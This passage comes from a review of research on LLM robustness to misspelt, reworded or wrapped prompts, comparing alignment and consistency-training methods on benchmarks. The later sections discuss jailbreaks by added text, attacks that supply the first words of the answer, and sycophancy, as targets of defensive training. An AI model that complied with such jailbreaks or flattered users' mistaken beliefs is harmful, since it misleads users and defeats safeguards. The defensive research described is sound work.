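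The fine-tuned self-denoiser learned from the same pairs, and its scores are the best evidence for this explanation. Fine-tuning made it better at repairing replaced words but doubled its small PDR for misspellings, as one would expect if the pairs mostly taught it to undo word replacements. But the model was already good at correcting spelling before fine-tuning, and any narrow fine-tuning can weaken an existing skill. The alignment adapters start with no effect, so they had no such skill to lose. The self-denoiser's increase in PDR for misspellings was also small enough to be noise.

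Other experiments show that misspelt training examples can help. Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on damaged text, which generally made it more robust, with some of the clearest gains on shuffled spellings and on questions about a passage. The best amount of damage to train on varied with the task and the type of damage. They studied this more precisely in a small model that continued number sequences. Without training on damaged sequences, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After training on sequences with half the numbers damaged, it could tolerate damage to 90% of the numbers, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed at 99.7%. Training with 90% of the numbers damaged lowered its accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

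However, a defence does not always need to train on misspelt examples. CoIN trained on none and still removed more than half of the damage from misspellings. But CoIN had far more training examples and also learned from the right answers, so a shortage of misspellings may matter more for a method trained on fewer pairs and without the answers.

This explanation is the easiest to test. One could keep the number of pairs at 2,882, vary the share of misspelt instructions from none to half, and train both the alignment adapters and the self-denoiser on each mixture. If the mixture causes the lag, both should do better on misspellings as that share rises.

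### A misspelt word reaches the model in pieces

A tokeniser has to split a misspelt word such as "clahsify" into fragments, and the way text is split can affect a model's accuracy even when no letter changes. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of tokenising the space before the answer letter in multiple-choice tests. Accuracy differed by as much as 11 points on one dataset, but by less than 3 points for every model on MMLU. With a misspelling, the model has to both combine the fragments and work out which word the writer intended.

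Models start combining word fragments very early. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split correctly spelt words that have their own token. To find which parts of the network reassemble the words, they swapped internal vectors between pairs of words, one that the model had reassembled and one that it had not. In Llama 2 7B, most of the reassembly begins in the second of 32 layers. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then combines that signal with the last fragment. Reassembly took about three layers for words in two pieces and about seven for words in six. Across 12 models, it happened mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

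Reassembly can fail even without a spelling mistake. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted almost the same next words as for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. A simple probe could distinguish successful splits from failed ones after the first few layers.

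Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, went further and split entire questions into single letters. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy on four tests, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. In the Llama model, only about a quarter of the original words were recognisable in the early layers, and most of the rest appeared much later. Removing the words' traces from the early layers onwards greatly reduced accuracy, but removing them only from later layers had little effect, so words that the model recovers late seem to help it little.

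These two experiments used correct spelling. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) studied typos, looking for the layer at which the intended word first becomes readable. Its method takes one token's vector from a given layer and passes it through the remaining layers without access to any other token. The word counts as readable if it is among the ten most likely outputs. In five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this first happened on average between 21% and 30% of the way through the network. In Llama 3 8B, that would be around layers 7 to 10. But the estimate depends on the method. A simpler one, which converts the vector directly into word probabilities, gave 43% to 72%.

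Some of the repair may happen in later layers. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave ten models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. For comparison, they split the correctly spelt word into the same number of tokens, to separate the effect of the typo from that of the split. They then identified the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos.

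All the models had many neurons that respond to typos in their middle layers, where Tsuji and colleagues think the model uses the wider context to repair the word. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while the Llama 3 family and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. But some of these neurons may be part of the damage rather than the repair, and the method cannot show which. Switching them off in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy by 13 points with a typo and by 16 points without one, so they are not specialised for typos.

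The middle layer is not an obviously wrong place to align, because the alignment loss also trains the adapters in the layers below, where most of the reassembly of misspelled words probably happens. Aligning there cannot improve repair in the last few layers, but the evidence that repair happens that late is weak. The scores also do not indicate that depth is the main problem, since alignment recovered similar shares of the lost performance in Llama 3 and in Flan-T5, where the aligned layer is the last of the encoder.

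Which components have adapters may matter more. Agrawal and colleagues attached adapters only to the query and value parts of attention. Queries help to determine which tokens attention draws on, and values are the information it passes on. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the values carried the signal between fragments, so the adapters can influence that step. But the feed-forward network combined the fragments, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't attach adapters to it, so training can change the network's input but not how the network processes that input.

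Alignment may also penalise harmless differences between representations. Lee and Lee found that misspelt Korean questions shifted a model's hidden representation in a characteristic direction whether or not the model answered correctly. A simple probe could recognise types of typo that were not in its training data. Garg and Beck could detect damaged English prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers, but predicting whether the model would answer correctly was much harder. A model's representation may therefore still encode that a word was misspelt even when the model interprets the word correctly. The alignment loss would penalise this difference along with real misunderstandings. This is a conjecture about the 2025 comparison, but it would explain how alignment can reduce the distance between representations without a matching gain in accuracy.

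To test the role of depth, one could align Llama 3 at layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 in turn, with and without adapters on the feed-forward networks, and measure the PDR for each type of edit. If early reassembly matters, the best layer for misspellings should be lower than the best layer for replaced words. Tsuji and colleagues' comparison would also be useful. If a correctly spelt instruction with unusual token splits does as much damage as a misspelt one, the splitting is the problem, but if it does much less, the wrong letters are the problem.

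## Do other tests with typos and swapped words agree?

The CoIPO paper comes closest to an independent check on the 2025 comparison. Yang and colleagues altered instructions with the same two methods, DeepWordBug and TextFooler. They tested several defences, including CoIN, which makes the hidden states of differently worded prompts more similar. They didn't test ensembling or self-denoising, so their results are evidence only about alignment.

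They compared four versions of each model. One had no extra training, and the other three were trained with plain fine-tuning, CoIN, or their own CoIPO, which compares answer probabilities instead of hidden states. All three methods used 25 datasets from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, in which they had paired every clean prompt with a noisy one. CoIN's training therefore included misspellings, which it had not in its original tests. Plain fine-tuning taught the model the right answers to noisy prompts without comparing those prompts with clean ones, so its results indicate roughly how much training on noisy prompts helps by itself.

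### NoisyPromptBench

Yang and colleagues built their test set, NoisyPromptBench, from PromptBench. It has eight clean instructions for each of five classification tasks. Two of the tasks, SST-2 and QNLI, were also in the 2025 comparison. The others are MNLI (whether one sentence implies another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates). Each instruction received four to eight random character-level or word-level edits. Other versions had irrelevant text added.

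Random edits should do less harm than edits chosen by a search, but the random edits in this paper were numerous and loosely controlled. In the paper's examples, TextFooler turned "its grammar" into "ses typist" and "must be only" into "didn be only". DeepWordBug turned one of the permitted answers, "Acceptable", into "Acceptabe". Agrawal and colleagues had prevented both methods from changing stop words or labels.

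### Two models with 7 billion parameters

The first model was Alpaca, which is based on Llama, and the second was Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns show how many percentage points less accurate each model was than on clean instructions.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Lost to word-level edits | Lost to character-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, untreated | 55.1% | 17.4 | 11.7 |
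| Llama-based, plain fine-tuning | 57.3% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-based, CoIN | 61.9% | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-based, CoIPO | 67.0% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untreated | 75.3% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning | 77.9% | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoIN | 82.9% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoIPO | 83.9% | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The results for the Llama-based model are consistent with the suggestion that alignment works better against large changes than subtle ones. CoIN removed 67% of the performance loss from word-level edits but only 40% of that from misspellings. With CoIN, misspellings reduced performance more than replaced words did on four of the five tasks, so the average does not depend on one unusual result.

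However, the untreated Llama-based model could barely do some of the tasks. With clean instructions, it scored 29.9% on identifying duplicate questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have given answers that weren't permitted. Some of CoIN's benefit may therefore come from teaching the model which answers are permitted. That would help most when an edit garbles the part of the instruction about the answer, as in "didn be only".

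The pattern disappears on Qwen2.5-7B, where CoIN removed 57% of the loss from word-level edits and 62% of the loss from misspellings. But this depends heavily on QNLI, where misspelling the instructions raised CoIN's accuracy by 2.5 points. Without QNLI, the figures are 64% and 42%, much like those for the Llama-based model. The QNLI scores may be unreliable, because the paper lists the permitted answers as "entailment" and "not_equivalent", while the task's usual second label is "not_entailment". If the models really received those instructions, even the clean versions were faulty, and an edit could have helped by obscuring the wrong label. The Qwen2.5-7B results are therefore weak evidence for or against the pattern.

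Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that rewrite the prompt before Qwen2.5-7B uses it. BATPrompt raised accuracy over the untreated model by 4.9 points on word-level edits and by 1.8 points on misspellings, but took about 16 seconds per prompt. PromptAgent scored only 37.9% on MRPC even with clean instructions, while the untreated model scored 61.2%. The paper compares PromptAgent's MRPC scores with CoIPO's averages over all five tasks, which exaggerates the gap, because CoIPO's clean score was 78.8% on MRPC and 83.9% on average. Neither method is the same as self-denoising, but BATPrompt's results don't support the idea that rewriting always helps most with misspellings.

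### Larger models

If misspellings were simply a milder problem than replaced words, they should do less damage at every size. They did more damage to the two larger Qwen2.5 models:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Lost to word-level edits | Lost to character-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untreated | 80.0% | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain fine-tuning | 80.2% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
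| Qwen2.5-14B, CoIN | 74.9% | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CoIPO | 85.0% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untreated | 84.2% | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, plain fine-tuning | 84.2% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, CoIN | 82.8% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, CoIPO | 85.4% | 0.0 | 0.9 |

As the untreated models got larger, the loss from word-level edits fell from 6.8 points to 1.6, but the loss from misspellings rose from 3.1 to 12.3. On the largest model, CoIN cut the loss from misspellings by 93%, from 12.3 points to 0.8, and slightly increased the loss from word-level edits. This is the reverse of the suggested divide and makes it hard to call CoIN unsuitable for subtle edits.

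The misspelt labels may explain why a larger model is, surprisingly, so much worse at coping with typos. A more capable model may be more likely to obey an instruction to reply with only "Acceptabe", and a scoring script would mark that reply wrong. Training on noisy prompts with correctly spelt answers would quickly fix this, which would explain why plain fine-tuning removed the whole loss. But Yang and colleagues do not report scores by task or describe the wrong answers for the larger models, so this is a guess. Scoring the misspelt labels as correct would test it.

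CoIN also failed badly on the 14-billion-parameter model, lowering accuracy on clean instructions by 5.1 points and increasing both losses. It worked on the smaller and larger models, so the cause is more likely to be an unsuitable training setting than the model's size. Yang and colleagues trained all three sizes with the same procedure, and the weight CoIN gives to the contrastive loss is known to matter. Still, anyone using CoIN would need to check its accuracy on clean instructions before relying on it.

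CoIPO had no comparable failure. It also did little harm to performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the scores of all three Qwen models by 4 to 9 points and lowered the Llama-based model's score by 0.9. On a set of short programming problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.8 points but raised the larger Qwen models' scores.

### Practice on noisy prompts

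Surprisingly, plain fine-tuning left a smaller loss than CoIN in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered four models and two types of edit. It was 0.05 points behind in the other. Most of CoIN's robustness gain here could therefore have come from training on noisy prompts, without any alignment of hidden states.

CoIN clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning in its original tests, where neither had such practice. CoIN may partly substitute for that practice, and so add little when a model has already had it.

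However, a model can also show a small loss because its clean accuracy is low. Fine-tuning reduced the Llama-based model's clean accuracy on MRPC from 62.0% to 41.0%, below the level of guessing, which left little room for a perturbation to lower it further. With misspelt instructions, that model's average accuracy was 54.1% after fine-tuning, 54.8% with CoIN and 61.0% with CoIPO. CoIPO's advantage over fine-tuning came from better performance on the tasks in general, and it shrank as the models grew. On misspelt instructions, it was 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the largest.

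The experiment lacks an important control, a model fine-tuned on the same tasks with only clean prompts. The training data included at least one of the test tasks, detecting duplicate questions, so some of the benefit may have come from learning the tasks rather than from the noise. By contrast, practice with the right answers does not explain the gains from Agrawal and colleagues' alignment method, because its training used no answers.

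Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, included the missing control. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 examples, and altered the instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. They divided the altered instructions equally among six kinds of damage:

- deleting stop words
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
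- replacing a quarter of the words with BERT's guesses
- inserting words that BERT suggested
- misspelling a quarter of the words

They then applied the same mixture of damage to three tests. These are the points lost on MMLU when every test instruction was damaged:

| Model | Trained on clean instructions | Trained on damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 4.8 |
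| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Training on damaged instructions removed between 2% and 13% of the loss, far less than in the CoIPO experiment. Scores on clean MMLU instructions stayed level or rose by up to half a point. Several differences could explain the small benefit. Deleting a quarter of the words can remove information that training cannot restore, and MMLU tests knowledge of facts that instruction tuning does not teach. The models also had to transfer what they learned to a test outside their training data.

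The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With every test instruction damaged, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.8% after training with half the instructions damaged and 50.6% after training with all of them clean. It scored 54.9% with no instruction tuning, so training on damaged instructions had only avoided a weakness that the clean training introduced. Qwen2.5 72B gained nothing on the same test.

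The third test, GSM8K, is hard to interpret. When Alajrami and colleagues damaged a quarter of the test instructions, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from about 80% to about 13%, although the undamaged questions alone should have kept it near 60%. The score then rose to about 45% when they damaged all the instructions. This looks like a scoring error in the partly damaged sets. When all the instructions were damaged, noisy training changed the scores of the three smallest models by less than a point in either direction.

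They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on instructions whose words they had shuffled completely, and the model did about as well on clean tests as a copy trained on intact instructions. It could apparently infer much of each task from the item and the answer. Some of the robustness gained from noisy training may therefore come from the model relying less on the instruction, rather than interpreting it better.

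Averages over six kinds of damage do not show whether the training helped more with typos or replaced words. Alajrami and colleagues give only one example of each, both from a question about the correct order of adjectives. Their Llama 3.1 70B model, trained entirely on damaged instructions, answered correctly when "sentence" became "sntnc", but not when "correct" became "following", which removed the point of the question.

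Training on noisy text has a clearer drawback in programming. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small code models on problem descriptions with altered letters, words or sentences. Compared with fine-tuning on clean descriptions, this usually reduced the relative loss, calculated in the same way as PDR, by about 4% to 6%. But it also usually lowered the share of clean problems solved by about 1% to 3%, so it may not be worthwhile if users rarely make mistakes.

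### Typos and word swaps in questions and answers

Several newer studies compare typos with swapped words, but they do not test ensembling or alignment, and most alter items rather than fixed instructions. They therefore help show which type of edit does more harm, but not which defence suits each type.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. For one version they added typos, and for another they had GPT-4o replace words without changing the meaning. The table gives the percentage points lost:

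| Model | Typos | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | −2.7 |

Typos did more harm than swapped words in every row, the opposite of the 2025 comparison. But both types of edit differed between the two comparisons. Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. Their replacement words were also much better than TextFooler's, and human raters gave about 98% of all GPT-4o's paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. Size helped a little with typos. The loss fell from 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B to 7.5 for the 32-billion-parameter version, without the sharp rise in the CoIPO paper. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models and likewise found noticeable losses in both small and large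 ones.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used lighter damage, altering about one word in ten. On a small sample of GSM8K problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% with clean text, 93% with words replaced by others that sound the same, 90% with letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, and 79% with adjacent letters swapped. None of these edits lowered its score on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the surrounding text can make up for a damaged word.

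Mathematics problems offer less help of that kind. In four smaller models, swapping characters made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when the swap changed a number, and 33% when it did not. Changing a number can change the problem itself, so some of these errors are not failures to read typos. Fixed instructions for classification rarely contain numbers, which is one reason to expect typos in them to do less harm. Extra reasoning did not prevent the losses either. Across four tests, typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points with it set to high.

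Typos can also do more harm than swapped words when the edits come from DeepWordBug and TextFooler themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used both to alter text that GPT-4o judged in a test of long answers to questions. GPT-4o's performance fell by about 11% with DeepWordBug and about 3% with TextFooler. The edits had been chosen to mislead a much smaller model, ModernBERT, and DeepWordBug had also misled that model more often, on 25% of the texts compared with 15.6% for TextFooler.

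*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found the reverse. When a language model graded altered student answers, synonyms reduced the reliability of its grades more than typos did. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning of an answer or broke its grammar, and the model marked such answers wrong, which may be the correct grade for the altered text.

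## Does alignment help against rewording and added text?

Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that representation alignment works well against large changes. Their test was narrow, because TextFooler replaced words in an instruction but kept its overall structure. Later experiments used fully rewritten templates, or added text around an unchanged request. With rewritten templates, alignment added little to the benefit of varied training examples. It helped more against added text, although training the model's outputs often worked as well or better.

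### Training on many templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose tasks did not appear in training. Each dataset came with several templates. In an example from one test dataset, the model has to decide whether a whispering couple or a tall person in front is the more likely reason that someone could not see a cinema screen. The requested answer is "the best option" in one template and "the most plausible cause" in another, and a third template puts the two options before the story.

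They compared CoIN, which aligns hidden states, and PPCL, which aligns answer probabilities, with simpler ways of using the templates. The baseline trained on one template per dataset. The other simple methods used all the templates but differed in how they sorted them into batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each weight update.

The scores below are Rouge-L scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The main figure is the average over templates, and the figure in brackets is the score on the worst template.

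| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.514 (0.308) | 0.479 (0.210) | 0.634 (0.416) | 0.639 (0.519) |
| One template per batch | 0.563 (0.449) | 0.534 (0.363) | 0.653 (0.462) | 0.645 (0.493) |
| All templates shuffled | 0.554 (0.406) | 0.531 (0.310) | 0.668 (0.485) | 0.642 (0.458) |
| All of an item's templates in one batch | 0.556 (0.452) | 0.524 (0.379) | 0.655 (0.467) | 0.648 (0.464) |
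| PPCL | 0.521 (0.368) | 0.531 (0.316) | 0.659 (0.480) | 0.649 (0.470) |
| CoIN | 0.529 (0.392) | 0.511 (0.302) | 0.673 (0.480) | 0.643 (0.530) |

On the two small models, neither CoIN nor PPCL beat training on one template per batch, and their worst-template scores were clearly lower. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were all within 0.01 of each other. CoIN had the highest average only on Qwen3 8B, where it beat shuffling by just 0.005. It also had the best worst-template score on Llama 3.1 8B, but the baseline came second.

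CoIN may therefore work better on larger models, though size may not be the reason. The two larger models were trained using only low-rank adapters, while the smaller ones were trained by updating all their weights.

Every method left a large gap between scores on the best and worst templates. Averaged over the four models, this gap ranged from 40% to 57% of the average score, with the baseline at the top. The raw scores give a gap of about 47% for PPCL, 43% for CoIN and 42% for one template per batch. CoIN reduced sensitivity to wording, but so did simply training on more wordings.

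Limited tuning may have put CoIN and PPCL at a disadvantage. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each loss on each model, but they tuned the weight of PPCL's extra term only on the small models and used Yan and colleagues' settings for CoIN unchanged. CoIN is known to be sensitive to its weight, so better tuning might narrow the differences.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. When models were scored on whether they ranked the right answer above the other permitted ones, PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, with an average accuracy of 58.7% against 56.4% for shuffling. On Qwen3 8B, all the methods were within 0.3 percentage points of each other by this measure.

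CoIN's original tests also suggested that rewording was not its strength, because it gained less on paraphrases than on misspellings or replaced words.

### Similar answers, different prompts

To find out why CoIN did not help more, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how well each trained model separated items from wordings. They took the similarity between hidden states for the same item under different templates and subtracted the similarity between those for different items. A high result means the hidden state depends more on the item than on the template.

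At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, CoIN scored 0.74 to 0.79 and no other method scored above 0.063. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and scored below the best simple method on the Llama models, for example 0.210 against 0.260 on Llama 3.2 1B.

A model generates its answer from its state at the end of the prompt, so similarity that appears only after the answer is added to the text comes too late to help. Agrawal and colleagues' alignment method trains on instructions without answers, so the finding is stronger evidence against CoIN than against alignment in general.

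Better separation at the end of the prompt did not always lead to better answers either. On Qwen3 0.6B, CoIN separated items better than any other method there, but its average score was 0.529, compared with 0.563 for one template per batch.

On new items from the training tasks, PPCL made answer probabilities more consistent across templates than any other method did on the two Llama models. On unseen tasks this advantage disappeared, and on Llama 3.2 1B PPCL became the least consistent method. Even on the training tasks, PPCL had little left to improve, because training on several templates had already reduced the divergence between a model's answers under different templates to between a half and a fifth of the baseline's.

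### Do the templates work against each other?

Training computes a gradient for each example, which shows how much and in which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Sadrieh and Štefánik computed gradients separately for each template of an item in the two Llama models. For 57% of the smaller model's weights and 64% of the larger model's trainable weights, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which depend most on the exact wording.

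These percentages overstate the conflict. If five templates pushed each weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the weights. The average cosine between two templates' gradients was about 0.54, so they agreed more than they disagreed. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by roughly a fifth.

Sadrieh and Štefánik use this conflict to explain why keeping an item's templates in separate batches works better. The scores only partly fit this explanation, because putting all the templates in one batch gave the highest worst-template scores on both small models.

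*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh's master's thesis on the same problem, tests the explanation more directly. For each weight, its new methods find the direction that most templates favour and average only the gradients that agree with it. On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation between templates on individual items, but it did not give the highest scores on the worst template. On the larger models, methods with an extra loss term gave steadier results on individual items. Conflicting gradients therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency in small models, but removing the conflict does not make a model perform well on a bad template.

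The thesis also found that few templates were consistently good or bad. On average, 54% of the variation on individual items came from how the template combined with the item, and on some tasks the share exceeded 70%. A vote over templates can help in this situation.

### Turning a vote into a training label

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use such a vote during training, so the finished model needs only one run per item. Their method does not need to know the right answers. For each item, it works as follows:

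1. The model labels the item under every template. If no label gets more than half the votes, the method skips the item.
2. The majority label becomes the training label under every template, including those that led to a different answer.
3. The method ranks the templates that voted with the majority by confidence, which is the model's score for the majority label minus its score for the best alternative. The top few become a reference group.
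4. Training pulls the answer probabilities under all the other templates towards the group's average. It also pulls the members of the group towards each other.

If all the templates agree and their typical confidence is high enough, they all join the reference group. The full loss is

loss = λ × cross-entropy + w × KL(other templates ‖ group average) + β × JS(within the group)

The weight w grows with the reference group's lead in confidence over the other templates. Suppose seven of ten templates produce "yes" and the reference group has three members. The third step then selects the three most confident "yes" templates, and the fourth pulls the other seven templates, four of which also produce "yes", towards those three.

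Because this loss compares answer probabilities, the method is a form of output consistency training, although Hejabi and colleagues call the last two terms representation alignment. The method also made hidden states more alike across templates, raising their average cosine similarity at the last token before the answer on 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.040 on average. On the four datasets where the labels mean the same thing for every item, the states for different labels did not move closer together, so the model had not just made all hidden states more alike.

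The main tests used Qwen2.5 3B. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the untrained model. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same label, and F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, pulls all the templates towards their average, whether or not they led to the majority answer.

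| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Full method | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the majority label. Pulling the probabilities together added about 0.6 points of F1 and did not improve agreement. Results on Llama 3.2 3B were similar, with agreement up 14.2 points and F1 up 8.0. The method still used correct answers indirectly, because Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on labelled validation data to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

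These gains look much better than those of CoIN and PPCL, even though both papers tested the same 11 datasets with templates from the same collection. But Hejabi and colleagues usually trained and tested on the same task, while Sadrieh and Štefánik tested on unseen tasks. Hejabi and colleagues also measured gains against an untrained model rather than one already trained on many templates. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 still rose in 74 of 80 combinations, by 7.6 points on average. Some combinations paired closely related datasets, such as different rounds of the same test of whether one sentence implies another.

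The method also generally helped on templates not used in training. Hejabi and colleagues held out five templates on each of four datasets and trained on five of the others, or ten where there were enough. F1 and agreement on the held-out templates generally rose, and more training templates usually helped. One dataset did slightly worse with ten than with five. It improved with 15, but those included the five test templates.

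When the majority is wrong, the method can make the model more consistent without making it more accurate. In the WiC dataset, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B's templates produced a majority on 99.6% of WiC's validation items, but those majority labels had an F1 of only 1.2%. Training raised agreement on the test items from 85.0% to 87.0% and lowered F1 from 11.5% to 10.0%. On Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while F1 fell from 35.4% to 29.8%. Skipping items without a majority does not help here, because most templates produce the same wrong answer.

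Hejabi and colleagues did not test typos or word-level edits, so their results do not show whether the method works better on large changes than on subtle ones.

### Text added around an unchanged request

Added text can change a model's behaviour even when the request stays the same. If a user mentions a mistaken belief before asking a question, the model may go along with it, which researchers call sycophancy. In a jailbreak, added text gets a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

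Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus the added text. Their activation consistency training minimises

average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ is the state before training, which stays fixed. The average covers every layer and every token in the matching suffix, the longest stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. If a user states an opinion and then asks a question, the suffix is the question. Training at all token positions had made the model unstable.

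Relying on the suffix shared by the original and altered prompts is a weakness when the added text comes last, because that suffix may then be only the marker that ends the prompt. Training still reduced the success of such attacks, but less effectively.

Like Agrawal and colleagues' alignment, this method uses a fixed clean target, but it compares representations token by token instead of averaging them first, and it does this at every layer rather than at just one.

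An experiment without training suggests that aligning all layers works better than aligning one. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and replaced its hidden states with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time with no replacement, 65% with replacement at one middle layer, and 86% with replacement at all layers. Aligning only the middle layer, as Agrawal and colleagues did with Llama 3, may therefore leave much of the added text's effect.

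Irpan and colleagues compared their method with an older form of output training. In this approach, the model first answers the clean prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. On jailbreaks they differed a good deal, as these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
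|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output training prevented far more attacks but probably also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The size of that increase is uncertain because the test used only 191 harmless requests, all deliberately chosen to look harmful. Adding the hidden-state loss to output training made no clear difference, perhaps because its weight was much smaller.

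The two methods also changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training reduced sycophancy but made the hidden states for clean and wrapped prompts less alike. A model can therefore learn to ignore added text without representing the two prompts more similarly.

### Where to impose consistency

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two more internal targets: the states inside the feed-forward networks, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Matching either one did much better than output training on the sycophancy test. On jailbreaks, matching attention weights did about as well as Irpan and colleagues' method.

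Output training worked better than the internal methods when the problem lay in the conversation or the reply rather than in text wrapped around a request. In one test, the attacker supplied the first words of the model's answer. Output training removed the effect completely, while the internal methods had almost nothing useful to match. In another, users repeatedly rejected the model's answers until its replies resembled emotional distress. Output training almost eliminated these replies, but all three internal methods made the problem worse.

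Training against one problem sometimes affected others. These are results for Gemma 3 27B, where lower is better in every column:

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Distress | Supplied first words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward states, on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Outputs, on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Outputs, on distress | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

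Training on distress raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreaks in this test, whereas Irpan and colleagues found a large improvement on Gemini.

The three internal methods may be more similar than they look. In Gemma 3 4B, they all shifted the model's hidden states in nearly the same direction, while output training shifted them in a different one. Copying one middle-layer state from an internally trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that only the trained model had answered correctly. A middle layer can therefore carry most of the correction after training, even if aligning that layer alone is not the best way to produce it.

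Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, combine the two approaches. Their loss compares answer probabilities, but they block the part of the gradient that would directly change how the model processes its response, so training has to reduce the loss by changing how the model represents the instruction. This avoids assuming that a small distance between vectors means similar behaviour, which is doubtful for cosine similarity.

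A stronger version alternates between training the first third of the model's layers to produce internal states that get past the defence and training the middle third to neutralise those states.

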